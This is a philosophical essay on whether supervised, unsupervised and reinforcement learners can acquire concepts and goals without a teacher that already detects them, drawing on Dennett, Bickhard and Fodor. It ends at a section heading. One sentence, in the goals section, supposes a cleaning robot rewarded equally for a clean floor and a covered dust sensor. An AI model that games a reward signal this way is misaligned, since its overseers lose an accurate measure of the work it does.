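# Whether a learning system can acquire concepts and goals without being given a detector for them

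## Learners, teachers and the homunculus problem

A learning system is an animal or machine whose behaviour changes with experience so that it gets better at some task. Many such tasks consist of telling one kind of thing from another, such as spam from ordinary mail or a tumour from healthy tissue. One common way to train a machine to do this is supervised learning, in which it learns from examples labelled with the correct output. It seems that whoever or whatever supplies the labels must already be able to recognise the thing in question. If so, supervised learning passes on an ability without explaining where it came from. A similar worry applies to goals, because a learner that works for rewards needs something to determine when a reward is due. Philosophers of mind call this kind of difficulty the homunculus problem, from the Latin for "little man", and have developed a test for telling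 harmless cases from fatal ones.

### Sorting mushrooms

Suppose a learner has to sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has used this example since at least *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* (1987), and programmers practise on a real version of it. *Recognising when you don't know* (2019) describes the data, which come with xgboost, a widely used machine-learning program. The data set pairs each mushroom's appearance with a label, edible or inedible. It comes entirely from the sections on the genera *Agaricus* and *Lepiota* in a North American field guide.

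The *target* is the category, property or outcome that a learner comes to recognise or pursue, in this case the property of being edible. A *detector* is any mechanism whose output varies reliably with whether the target is present. Experienced foragers, laboratory tests for toxins and human stomachs are all detectors. A detector need not understand anything. A *teaching signal* is the information that determines how a learner changes. In the field-guide data, it is the label that stands for "edible" or "inedible".

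The copy of the data in xgboost leaves out which value means "edible", so anyone who wants to know has to look up the original in a public archive. The omission makes no difference to the training. A program that learns from the data can become a good detector while its user still doesn't know which group is safe to eat.

A *concept* requires more than that. It is a learned or innate capacity to sort things as belonging to a kind and to use that sorting in thought or action. Harnad (2005) emphasises only the use, arguing in *To Cognize is to Categorize* that our categories consist in the different ways we behave towards different kinds of things, such as eating them, fleeing from them or describing them. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about and towards which it corrects its course. A forager who finds the path to the mushroom patch flooded and goes round by the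 ridge has the goal of reaching the patch. Systems can share a concept but have different goals. For example, a cook and a poisoner may be equally good at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones but pick different ones.

The target also depends on the alternatives the learner faces. Harnad answers the question "Is this an edible mushroom?" with "Compared to what?" A learner needs to separate the edible kinds from the kinds it might confuse with them, and those may differ between the suburbs of Tbilisi and the suburbs of Atlanta. The field-guide data cover only two genera, and neither is *Amanita*, the genus of the death cap. A detector that works flawlessly on the data is therefore not guaranteed to work in a wood where death caps grow.

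### What the learner receives and what changes it

In supervised learning, the learner receives descriptions of mushrooms with their labels. A very simple learner might have three inputs: white gills, a ring on the stem, and a smell of almonds. Each input is 1 if the mushroom has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. The learner multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A total near 1 means "edible" and a total near 0 means "poisonous".

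Say the weights are 0.4 for white gills, 0.3 for the ring and 0.5 for the almond smell. Along comes a poisonous *Lepiota* with white gills and a ring but no smell of almonds. The learner's output is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which leans towards "edible". The label is 0. The error is the label minus the output, so −0.7, and every weight now changes by the same rule:

new weight = old weight + rate × error × input

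The rate is a small number that limits how far a single example can move the weights. With a rate of 0.1, the weight for white gills falls from 0.4 to 0.33 and the weight for the ring from 0.3 to 0.23. The almond weight does not change, because its input was 0. If the same mushroom appeared again, the output would be 0.56, which is still wrong but less so. Many such steps, over many mushrooms, bring the weights to values that separate the two piles, if such values exist. Large neural networks have layers of weights and need a longer calculation to divide the error among them, but they also change by small steps that reduce an error.

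Everything in this procedure is arithmetic, and information about poison enters it at one point only. That point is the label.

Unsupervised learning finds structure in examples that have no labels or rewards attached. One standard method starts with two imaginary "average" mushrooms, picked more or less at random. It assigns each real specimen to the nearer average, moves each average to the middle of its specimens, and repeats until nothing shifts. The two resulting groups may be white mushrooms and brown ones, rather than the categories that labels would have marked. Harnad (1996) used the same mushroom example in an online discussion, *Re: Categorisation and Prototypes*, to explain that unsupervised learning groups similar objects, whereas supervised learning has to group the *right* objects, and raw similarity may mislead the learner.

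Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning that treats part of the data as the answer and predicts it from the rest, so nobody has to label anything. For example, the gill colour can be hidden in each mushroom's description, and the learner can predict it from the cap, the ring and the smell. The difference between the real gill colour and the predicted one is an error, which can replace the label's error in the formula above. Language models learn most of what they know this way, by predicting the next piece of a text. Another example is the autoencoder, which *Debt-free intelligence*, by Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, describes as a network that has to copy its input to its output through a narrower layer in the middle. The whole input will not fit through that layer, so the network has to extract regularities that let it compress the input.

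In reinforcement learning, the remaining kind, the learner works out which actions to take from a reward that scores their results. It receives a description of a mushroom, eats the mushroom or walks on, and gets a number, perhaps +1 for a meal, −10 for a night of vomiting, or 0 for walking on. The *reward function* is the rule or mechanism that turns situations into these numbers. In many versions, the difference between the actual and predicted rewards is the error, which goes into a formula much like the one above to change the learner. A reward gives less information than a label because it scores only what the learner did, so a learner that walks past every mushroom never finds out which ones it could have eaten.

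Cangelosi and Harnad (2002) think that people acquire most of the categories they do not inherit by roughly this kind of trial and error, corrected by the consequences of sorting things rightly or wrongly. They add that this learning depends on "a substantial inborn gift", the ability to find the features that matter. The learner must also survive its mistakes. Harnad describes the feedback from poisonous mushrooms as "somewhat dramatic", and it may kill the learner before it has learned the category.

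### The viewer behind the eye

The homunculus fallacy is the mistake of explaining an ability by appealing to a part that already has it. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the word "homunculus" was first used in biology for the fully formed little people that theorists in the Aristotelian tradition supposed to exist inside the embryo, to explain how it could develop into an adult.

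The usual example of the homunculus problem comes from theories of vision. Light enters the eye and forms an image on the retina. If a theory then adds an inner viewer that looks at this image, as a person looks at a cinema screen, it still has to explain how that viewer sees. If the viewer sees by means of an image of its own, it needs a second viewer inside it, and that one needs a third. If the viewer simply sees, the theory has left seeing unexplained.

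In *Brainstorms*, a collection of essays on the mind, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave the difficulty its general form and called it Hume's Problem, after David Hume. Any psychology that could explain human behaviour has to assume representations inside the head, such as images, maps, messages and ideas. But something is a representation only to someone who can use it. That user must have understanding, beliefs and goals, and so is a homunculus. Psychology therefore needs homunculi, but explanations that rely on them are circular or regress infinitely. Hume tried to avoid homunculi by having ideas bring about one another through association, with no one directing them. Dennett judges that this did not work and could not have.

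Gilbert Ryle, a mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, made a related argument about intelligent action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains, if acting intelligently always required a prior theoretical operation, such as recalling the right rule, nobody could ever begin. That operation can itself be intelligent or not, so to be intelligent it would need another operation before it, and so on without end.

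### Dennett's test

Dennett argues that homunculi are a problem only when they "duplicate entire the talents they are rung in to explain". His model is how programmers worked in the 1970s. A programmer who wanted a computer to understand questions in English would draw a chart of boxes, each with a job that seems to need a little man to do it, such as evaluating, remembering or overseeing. The programmer then replaced the homunculus in each box with a team of smaller, less intelligent ones, and repeated this until the homunculi only had to add or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Dennett told Big Think that this regress is finite rather than infinite.

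The mushroom sorter passes the test easily. Its one step that seems to require intelligence, "decide whether this is edible", breaks down into reading three inputs, multiplying them by weights, adding the products and comparing the total with a threshold. None of these smaller steps can recognize a mushroom by itself.

Dennett also described the same idea as a loan, and Davies-Barton and colleagues build their paper on this image. A theorist who calls something in the brain a "signal" or a "message" takes out a loan of intelligence, because a message is useless without something that can read it. The loan is fine if the theorist later shows how unintelligent parts do the reading. Davies-Barton and colleagues argue that one influential theory of perception can never show this. If the senses send the brain messages in a code, the brain needs to know in advance which messages are possible, how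 likely each one is, which features of the world go with which stimuli, and what the code is. It cannot have learned all this by perceiving, because on this theory perceiving depends on already knowing it. So the theory relies on an unexplained homunculus even though it never mentions one, and a theory of learning could have the same problem.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the scheme was "basically right" but regretted the picture of an orderly committee. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and influence, and that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early.

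Figdor has a more serious objection, that parts can share the abilities of the whole without undermining the explanation. A planet rotates partly because the nuclei of its atoms rotate (an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober), and nobody calls that explanation circular. She finds the same pattern in the study of learning. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of reinforcement learning in which whole animals anticipate and predict, and they suggested that it might also fit groups of neurons. Figdor considers such descriptions legitimate because we are already somewhat familiar with the ability and equations specify when any system has it.

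She seems right that repetition is not a fault in itself. But her own account relies on the equations for its explanation, and a theory consisting only of the claim that "the whole predicts because its parts predict" would leave prediction unexplained. So the test still holds in a slightly weaker form: a part may have the same ability as the whole, as long as the theory separately explains what that ability is and how anything comes to have it.

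Dennett describes the trick of building a program that really learns as getting "the teacher out of the learner", because a system that a programmer has to keep rewiring by hand is not learning. Supervised learning manages this much, since no programmer sets the weight for white gills. But a teacher outside the system still supplies the labels, and Dennett devised his test for the parts of a mind, not for a teacher outside it. With the field-guide data, the teacher is a book, whose authors relied on earlier mycologists and on the experience of people who ate poisonous mushrooms. Does that line of teachers, followed back far enough, run through detectors that can do less and less until only mechanisms remain, or did each teacher already have the whole ability that the next one learned?

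## The argument that a teacher must already detect the target

If every teacher already had the whole ability that its pupil acquired, supervised learning could spread a concept but never start one. No single text seems to state this objection in full. Reconstructed from its scattered parts, with C for any concept such as *edible mushroom*, it goes like this:

1. To learn C by supervised learning, a learner needs a signal that varies with whether each example is C.
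2. Whatever produces that signal detects C.
3. The producer is either outside the learner or inside it.
4. If it is outside, the learner has received the concept from elsewhere, and its origin is still unexplained. If it is inside, either the learner acquired it by learning, which raises the same question again, or it is innate.
5. So supervised learning is never the first source of a concept.

Neural network researchers met a practical form of this worry early on, when they asked whether brains could learn by back-propagation, the standard calculation for dividing an output error among the layers of a network. Francis Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects", and *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) dates the debate from that article. This review treats wiring as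 historically the major criticism, because information about errors would have to travel backwards through the network. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, thought the wiring problem "rather superficial", since the brain has many pathways from later layers back to earlier ones. He thought the most serious objection was that back-propagation "requires a teacher to supply the desired output for each training example", whereas people learn most things without one. According to *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* (2018), most earlier models of one visual skill still relied on a supervisory signal, without explaining where in the brain it might originate.

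These objections concern brains, which have no one to label their inputs. The five-step argument is broader because it applies even when there is a labeller.

### What the signal has to carry

The first premise is nearly true by definition. If the labels were unrelated to edibility, the corrections to the weights would be too, and the learner could come to sort by edibility only by luck. But the labels don't have to be right every time. Suppose a labeller gets each mushroom right with probability 0.8. The average label is then 0.8 for edible mushrooms and 0.2 for poisonous ones. If gills, ring and smell separate the two kinds, a learner whose outputs approach these averages will still put every edible mushroom above 0.5 and every poisonous one below. The averages are equal only if the probability is 0.5, in which case the learner can't learn edibility from the labels.

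The argument goes wrong in its second premise, that whatever produces the signal detects C. The learner needs only a signal that correlates with C on the training examples. A detector's output must also vary reliably with C on other examples.

Suppose a collector picks mushrooms in a valley where every edible one happens to grow in pasture and every poisonous one in woodland. A device labels each specimen by where it grew, 1 for pasture and 0 for woodland. The labels match edibility perfectly in this valley, but the device does not detect edibility, and in the next valley it mislabels the edible mushrooms that grow in woodland. A learner with this device as its teacher receives each mushroom's gills, ring and smell, but not its location. If a smell of almonds distinguishes the edible kinds in both valleys, and the learner has put most of its weight on that smell, it will still sort mushrooms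 correctly in the second valley, even where the device mislabels them.

If mushrooms from pasture also tend to have drier caps, and the learner has an input for dryness, it may learn to detect dry caps instead. The feature it learns depends on its inputs and on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than another that fits its data equally well.

A defender of the premise could reply that somebody must have chosen to label by location rather than, say, by day of the week, and that this person knew something about edibility. That will often be true of machines. But a teaching signal can also be in place because it happened to work. Animals whose signals track the wrong thing tend to starve or poison themselves, so the survivors are those whose signals track edibility well enough.

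This difficulty is closely related to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard describes a mental state, COW, that is supposed to represent cows but also occurs in response to a horse on a dark night. The problem is to explain why COW represents "cow" rather than "cow or horse on a dark night". If someone who mistakes horses for cows on dark nights labels photographs taken only by day, the labels will be identical to those of a perfect cow detector, and no one could tell from the training data which of the two produced them.

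Bickhard discusses a proposal that the state represents cows because its mistaken responses to horses depend on its correct responses to cows. Horses would not set it off unless cows did, but cows would set it off even if horses never did. Bickhard objects that only an observer who can already tell cows from horses could check this. His objection means that the learner cannot use the proposal to find out what the labeller detects, though the proposal could still be correct as an account of it.

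Even a producer that detects C may not have the concept. Bickhard and Campbell (1996), in *Topologies of Learning and Development*, point out that a frog's detection of a fly is no more mysterious in principle than a photocell that opens a door. A photocell does not use its sorting in thought, and a chemical test for toxins does not have the concept of a mushroom. Premise 2 requires only detection, but premise 4 claims that the learner *received the concept*, which requires a teacher who had it.

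Premise 3's division into outside and inside assumes that a single thing produces the teaching signal. Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network that Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, built a network for which this is false. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of dot patterns, one for each eye, that reveal a surface in depth only when combined. Small modules received neighbouring patches of these images, and each module changed so that its output agreed better with its neighbour's. Nobody labelled the images, but the network learned to detect the depth of the curved surfaces. The teaching signal was the disagreement between two modules, neither of which could detect depth at the start. The designers did supply the assumption that neighbouring parts of an image have common causes in the world.

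Strictly speaking, this is unsupervised learning, so it doesn't change the conclusion about supervised learning. But it shows that an internal teaching signal need not come from a finished detector, learned or innate.

### Circularity, regress and transfer

Premise 4 mixes three complaints that call for different answers.

An explanation is circular if it assumes the ability it sets out to explain. It would be circular to say that a learner came to recognise edible mushrooms by checking its guesses against its own ability to recognise them. Explanations of ordinary supervised learning aren't circular in this way. When a parent who can read teaches a child who can't, the explanation of how the child learned doesn't assume that the child could already read.

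Not every detector has to come from teaching, so there need not be an endless regress in which the parent also needed a teacher, who needed another, and so on. Nobody taught the human gut to react to toxins by vomiting. Bickhard and Campbell make the same point about frogs, whose detection of flies only has to work well enough for them to survive and reproduce. Natural selection can produce such a mechanism by keeping the variants that work, without anything that recognises flies.

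However, it matters how much is innate. Bickhard, in *Learning is Scaffolded Construction*, objects that theories of innate concepts push the problem onto evolution. If no process could make a representation out of parts that are not representations, then natural selection couldn't do it either. A chain of teachers would therefore end in a homunculus if it ended in an innate concept of *edible mushroom*, but not if it ended in a gut reaction to certain chemicals, which is a mechanism.

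This also weakens the argument's conclusion. A learner can use an innate detector to acquire a concept that the detector does not itself embody. For example, nausea responds to toxins in the gut some time after a meal. A learner that treats nausea as the label "poisonous" for whatever it ate may come to recognise poisonous mushrooms by sight, before it eats them. Nothing in its history or its gut could do that before, so in such a case the ability first comes from learning from labels.

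Critics who call supervised learning mere transfer object that it doesn't explain how the teacher got the concept. They accept that the pupil really learned something and don't claim a logical fault. Their objection is sometimes fair. Hinton describes a network that reads handwritten digits, with 256 inputs that register ink and 10 outputs, one for each digit. The people who labeled the training images could already tell a 3 from a 7. Training explains how the network learned that distinction but not where the distinction came from, which is a question for the history of arithmetic.

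The word "mere" is harder to defend. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) emphasised that back-propagation creates useful new features in the hidden units, the units between input and output, for which no one provides a correct answer. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes a network trained to work out how a surface curves from a shaded picture of it, whatever the direction of the light. The training examples were simple curved surfaces generated for the purpose. Although nobody had trained the hidden units to respond to bars or edges, they came to respond best to bars and edges at particular orientations, much as certain cells do in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

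"Transfer" is also the wrong word because the teacher may lack the ability that the learner acquires. A program that draws a surface from an equation can calculate the curvature from the same equation, without using the picture. It counts as a curvature detector because its labels vary reliably with the curvature, but it can't get the curvature from the shading, as the network learned to do. Similarly, a chemist's test detects toxins without using a mushroom's looks, but a forager can learn from its results to recognise poisonous mushrooms by sight.

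Churchland and Sejnowski also discuss NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Researchers averaged the activity of the network's 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-sound pairs, then compared the resulting patterns. Vowels formed one group and consonants another in every network they analysed, even though the starting weights differed. This is weaker evidence of novelty than the surface-curvature network provides, because the labels were sounds and may already have described vowels in similar ways. It seems safe to say that a teacher fixes the right answers on the training examples, and that the learner may have to invent its own way of reaching them.

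### The same argument about goals

The argument also applies to goals, with reward in place of labels. To learn to pursue a goal G, a reinforcement learner needs a reward that depends on whether G has been achieved, so whatever provides the reward must detect G. If that detector is outside the learner, the goal came from a trainer. If it is inside, the learner either had it from the start or acquired it through an earlier reward, which also required a detector. So reinforcement learning is never the first source of a goal.

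The step from detection to transfer is even weaker for goals than for concepts, because a thing can detect G without wanting it. Suppose a rat's cage has a lever that releases food, and a switch under the lever detects every press. The rat may come to push aside obstacles to press the lever, but the switch doesn't act to bring presses about, so it has no goal to transfer. The experimenter who installed the switch did have a goal, but a rat that finds beetles under loose bark learns in much the same way without an experimenter. In both cases, food works as a reward only because the rat's body needs it and the rat's brain responds to getting it. These are innate starting points, like the gut's reaction to toxins.

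A reward can also correlate with a target that nothing detects. If a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever a dust sensor registers no dust, a clean floor and a covered sensor earn the same reward. If only the floor changes the reading during training, the reward correlates perfectly with a clean floor, even though nothing in the robot or the sensor detects clean floors as such.

### Meno's question and Piaget's copy

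The puzzle behind this argument appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how someone can look for something without knowing at all what it is, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Socrates restates the question as a dilemma in which people cannot inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

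Socrates answers that learning is recollection. The soul learned everything before this life and only has to remember it. To demonstrate this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry about how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. Because recollection places the knowledge in the learner from birth, it doesn't explain how the soul first learned it.

The demonstration suggests a better answer than the theory does. The boy first proposes to double the side. When he sees that this gives four times the area, he knows he was wrong, so he can test an answer before he can produce the right one. Labels provide a test for a learner that has none of its own. The mushroom sorter can start without information about what edible mushrooms look like, because the error measures how far off its last guess was.

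The psychologist Jean Piaget gave the puzzle a modern form, the copy argument. He argued that our representations of the world cannot be copies of it, because we would already have to know what the world is like in order to make the copies. Bickhard cites this as one of several ways to show a circularity in the usual theories of representation. The argument is convincing for a portrait painter, who has to look at the sitter to make the copy, but less convincing for a boot that leaves a matching print in mud, since making the print requires no knowledge of boots. It is also less convincing for a learning system, because the rule that changes the system's weights is more like the boot than the painter.

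Bickhard would answer that a print is not a representation *for the mud*. In Morse code, three dots stand for S only because someone already knows the letter, the dots and the link between them. He makes the same point about trained neural networks in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*. Training sets up a correspondence between patterns of activity and categories in the world, but only the designer, the user or an observer knows what the patterns correspond to. The mushroom labels are an example, since their meaning has to be looked up in an archive.

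### Errors that a system can detect for itself

To work out what would give the system itself a stake in being right, Bickhard and Campbell ask what learning requires. Learning changes a system, and a change is appropriate only when something has gone wrong, since altering a system that is succeeding risks undoing whatever made it succeed. So learning requires error, and the error has to make a difference inside the system, because a mistake that only an outside observer can notice cannot guide the learner's next change.

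Bickhard and Campbell next ask where such an error could come from. If it arose entirely inside the system, the system could already tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones. In their view, it would then have no need to learn, because it could keep processing until it reached an acceptable result. If the system instead received inputs but never produced any outputs, no input, not even pain, could count as a correction, because nothing the system did would have caused it. They conclude that a learner has to act, and that something outside it, or outside the part of it that is learning, has to respond.

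The argument also covers learners who can recognise a wrong answer on their own, like the boy in the *Meno*. One part of a system may produce attempts while another part tests them, so that the tester is outside the part that learns. Such a system can learn only what its tester could already accept as correct.

Bickhard writes that when a system cannot detect its own errors, any supposed learning is "pre-formed or pre-designed". A system with no outputs can still change with the statistics of its inputs, and Bickhard and Campbell concede that this might be considered a form of learning. But they object that everything that makes the system change one way rather than another was in its design before the first input arrived. It can only select among responses that the design already contained.

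Pain and other innate error signals help, but Bickhard and Campbell think they cannot be the general answer, because much learning happens without reward or punishment. They propose that, in general, an error is any input the system is not prepared to handle, given what it has just done. In a simple automaton, reaching a condition for which it has no instruction could be enough to trigger learning, without anyone having marked that condition as an error beforehand.

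Bickhard calls his positive theory interactivism. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if the shadow of a hawk passes, it had better jump into the water. To choose between these actions, the frog needs some indication of what it could do now and what would follow. Bickhard proposes that one pointer picks out the routine for flicking the tongue, and another picks out the internal state in which that routine should end. After flicking its tongue, the frog either enters that state or doesn't, and this internal difference can influence what happens next. The frog implicitly represents that its surroundings are of the kind where flicking the tongue leads to eating, without having to represent a fly. This representation can be false, and the frog can find that out when the routine doesn't end in the indicated state.

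Bickhard explains the representation of objects in the same way. A child can look at a toy block, chew it, drop it or throw it, and each of these possibilities leads back to the others. This web of possibilities survives if the child puts the block in a toy box, but not if somebody burns it. In the most primitive sense, representing a block means anticipating these possibilities and how they connect. The world cannot impress such anticipations on a passive mind, so the learner has to construct them, at first by blind trial and error, and discard those that fail.

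Bickhard's account still needs a detector by any reasonable definition, because something in the frog has to register whether it entered the indicated state. But this detector responds to the frog's own condition rather than to the fly. It compares the state in which a process ended with the state in which a pointer indicated that it would end. Dennett's test permits this, because a simple mechanism can compare two internal states with far less ability than recognising a fly takes.

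This move is limited because the frog can only notice errors that affect its internal states. If it caught a pellet that tasted, felt and went down exactly like a fly but contained no nourishment, it would enter the expected state and register no error. Its check tracks whatever leads to that state, so the problem of the horse on the dark night recurs, now with outcomes. Bickhard could readily accept this, since on his view the frog never represented flies as such. But most of the explanation of how a learner acquires the concept of a fly then has to come from the richer webs of anticipation, which he only outlines.

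A check on anticipations also leaves goals unexplained. It can explain how an animal learns what leads to what, but not why the animal seeks some of those outcomes and avoids others. A frog could anticipate perfectly that sitting still under a hawk leads to being caught, sit still anyway, and be caught without any error in its anticipation.

The claim that a system without outputs cannot learn seems too strong. The learner that predicts a mushroom's hidden gill colour never acts on the mushroom, but its prediction can still fail. Bickhard and Campbell could reply that the designer fixed in advance how the learner would respond to the failure. But a frog's ways of revising its anticipations also have an origin, and Bickhard and Campbell themselves trace such know-how ultimately to blind variation and selection. If having a starting rule disqualified a system from learning, nothing would learn.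 Their argument looks better without the demand for action. Learning needs a failure that has an effect inside the system, and a failed prediction can have one whether or not the learner caused the failure.

Brains seem to register failures of this kind. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, from 2026, lists studies that found mismatch responses in humans, other primates, mice and birds, and interprets these responses as a coding of errors. Such recordings are evidence that animals have their own teaching signals without a labeller, but they do not show where the first expectations came from. Bickhard and Campbell think that a learner can construct them blindly, whereas the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a learner cannot try out a concept it does not already have.

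## Fodor's argument that new concepts cannot be learned

Fodor illustrated his argument with a common type of psychology experiment, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) describe in *Radical Concept Nativism*. An experimenter makes up a word, "flurg", and privately decides that it means *green*. The subject sorts cards into flurg and not flurg, and the experimenter tells her after each card whether she was right. She may first guess that "flurg" means *circle*, drop the guess when the experimenter rejects a red circle, and eventually settle on *green*. Psychologists called this concept learning. But to guess that the flurg cards are the green ones, she had to think of cards as green, so she already had the concept GREEN. She learned only which of her concepts the experimenter had in mind.

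Fodor thought this was true of anyone who learns by testing hypotheses against experience. For any concept C, the argument runs roughly as Deigan (2021) sets it out in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*:

1. To learn C by testing hypotheses, a learner must entertain a hypothesis about Cs, which experience can then confirm.
2. To entertain a hypothesis about Cs, the learner must already be able to think about Cs.
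3. Anyone who can think about Cs has the concept C.
4. So the learner already has C and can't learn it in this way.

This rules out concept learning altogether only if there is no other way to learn a concept, and Fodor thought there was none. People might acquire a concept from a pill, an operation or a blow to the head, but that wouldn't count as learning. In learning, experience provides evidence for what people come to think, and the only process Fodor could find that uses evidence this way was forming and testing hypotheses.

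By a concept Fodor meant a mental representation, a component from which a mind builds its thoughts.

### From carburetors to every concept

Fodor changed his mind about which concepts the argument covers. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), his main claim was about expressive power, the range of things a system can express with its basic symbols and its rules for combining them. A learner can test a hypothesis about a new concept only if it can state the hypothesis in terms of concepts it has, and in that case the new concept was already within its range. So learning doesn't extend the range. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to the fact that nobody can write a Python program that enables Python to express something it couldn't express before.

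The 1975 book is unclear on whether combining old concepts into a new one counts as learning. In a 1981 essay, Fodor allowed that it could. Suppose "flurg" means *green or square*. A subject who notes that one flurg card is green and another is square can combine the two concepts during the experiment. Fodor suggested that the combination might at first exist only as a hypothesis, and become available to memory and reasoning once the evidence had confirmed it. On this view, people could learn combined concepts such as BIG BLACK CAT.

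Fodor thought they could not learn CAT, however, because hardly any concept expressed by a single word is a combination of simpler concepts. His best-known example is the verb "paint". It can't just mean *cover with paint*, because a paint factory that explodes over a crowd doesn't paint the crowd. Adding that a person must do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket of paint hasn't painted their shoes. Adding that the person must do it on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo covered the tip of his brush with paint on purpose, and he wasn't painting his brush. After many failures of this kind, Fodor concluded that most such concepts, even CARBURETOR, are primitive, meaning that they have no simpler concepts as parts, and therefore innate. He ended the essay by admitting that he was not convinced himself.

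The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburetors. Laurence and Margolis think this reply is weak because it gives a reason to reject Fodor's conclusion without identifying the faulty step in his argument. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradoxes, which persuade no one that crossing a room is impossible but are still worth solving.

In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor withdrew the exception for complex concepts. To test whether the flurg things are those that are green or triangular, a learner has to think of things as green or triangular, and by step 3 anyone who can do that already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. The argument now applied to concepts with or without parts, and Fodor called the idea of concept learning "per se confused".

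But he also stopped inferring that concepts are innate. He proposed that people learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what cats, for example, tend to be like, and that a purely biological process in the brain then gets from the stereotype to the concept CAT. Margolis and Laurence (2011) reply in *Learning Matters* that if all learning is hypothesis testing, his argument rules out learning stereotypes too. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, they might learn concepts that way as well. So it seems that Fodor has to give up either his argument or his account of acquisition, though the reply doesn't settle which.

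### Proposing and judging

In the flurg experiment, the subject proposes what "flurg" might mean and the experimenter judges her answers. The argument that a teacher must already detect the target is about the experimenter, because whatever judges the answers must respond to greenness. Fodor's argument is that the subject can't confirm a hypothesis she is unable to form, however she gets her feedback.

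A reply to one argument may therefore not answer the other. The example of nausea as a label shows that the judge can be much simpler than the concept the learner acquires. But Fodor would still ask how the person who felt sick came to consider *mushroom with white gills* as the kind to avoid. Conversely, a learner born with every concept in the dictionary would still need a signal to find out which one "flurg" stood for, and the regress of teachers is about where that signal comes from.

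Fodor's argument applies less clearly to learners that never explicitly formulate a hypothesis. The simple mushroom sorter adjusts three weights after each label without representing the hypothesis that edible mushrooms smell of almonds. Rule and Piantadosi note that a defender of Fodor can extend the argument to neural networks, because the designer fixes the possible settings of the weights in advance and training only selects among them. But the fact that a network could have had a setting doesn't mean it already had a corresponding thought. Margolis and Laurence make a similar point about people. If the hypothesis testing is merely implicit, the learner need not represent the concept beforehand, so learning it isn't circular. Fodor could answer that the mushroom sorter acquires only a detector. That is a reasonable answer for a system with three weights, but he would need a separate argument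 to show that no concept ever forms this way.

### Dances, swans and zebras

Margolis and Laurence reject both claims in the argument, that hypothesis testing can't produce a new concept and that nothing else counts as learning one. To answer the charge of circularity, they describe a dancer who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches her classmates, forms an idea of the sequence, notices mistakes, and watches again. Eventually she realises that she has left out only one move, casting up before the final turn. She now has all the evidence she needs, but only afterwards does she put the eight moves together in a single thought. She therefore doesn't need to have the concept already to confirm her hypothesis.

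A more cautious dancer might put the whole sequence together and then watch once more to check it, so she would have the concept before she finished testing it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time, and that forming the concept and confirming it can be parts of the same process. Fodor required only that the learner not have the concept before the learning starts, and this dancer had never thought of the sequence when the class began.

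Fodor would probably answer that she could think of it. She knew each move and what "followed by" meant, so by his standard she had the concept of the whole dance before she saw it. The disagreement is then over whether having all the parts and a way of combining them is enough for having the combination.

Margolis and Laurence also describe learning without any hypothesis. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN, but has never imagined a swan that wasn't white, sees a black one. Her visual system registers both properties, and she immediately forms the concept BLACK SWAN. She could ask whether this was the right concept and look for more evidence, but she doesn't have to.

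Primitive concepts are harder to account for, because a learner can't assemble them from simpler ones. For these, Margolis and Laurence borrow Fodor's own theory of what concepts represent, which Bickhard criticised. The theory holds that a state represents cows if cows set it off and its mistaken responses to horses depend on its correct responses to cows. If that theory is right, acquiring the concept ZEBRA means gaining some mechanism that connects a mental symbol to zebras in this way.

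They suggest how a child might acquire one. The child sees some zebras, records their shape, stripes and way of moving, and links these to a new mental symbol. Anything that looks similar then sets off the symbol, including a horse in bad light. But the child also tends to assume that animals of a kind share a hidden nature that explains their appearance. If she finds out that the horse lacks the zebras' hidden nature, she stops judging it to be a zebra. That makes the symbol's response to horses depend on its response to zebras, as the theory requires. She never tests a hypothesis about what ZEBRA applies to. Her innate equipment is general, and would have given her GIRAFFE if she had met giraffes instead.

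Fodor replied that this shows how someone might *acquire* a concept by learning something else. The ancient Greeks who believed stars were holes in the heavens could still think about stars, so a false and badly supported theory can connect a person to the right thing. A person might even get the theory from being dropped on their head. He thought that the person has not learned the concept in either case.

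Margolis and Laurence answer that a few flukes can't show that concept learning is impossible, just as penguins don't show that birds can't fly. They don't define learning, and point out that Fodor can hardly demand a definition when he thought that hardly anything could be defined. They list three features of typical learning. The learner changes because of contact with its surroundings, the system that changes has the function of changing in that way, and what the learner experiences is related in content to what it learns. The child's encounter with zebras has all three features, while a blow to the head has at most the first.

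Margolis and Laurence seem right that this is learning in any ordinary sense. Whether it produces a concept depends on the borrowed theory, which Bickhard rejects. They say they use the theory only as an illustration and that similar accounts would work with other theories, but a critic could reasonably ask for such an account.

### Reaching a hypothesis by luck

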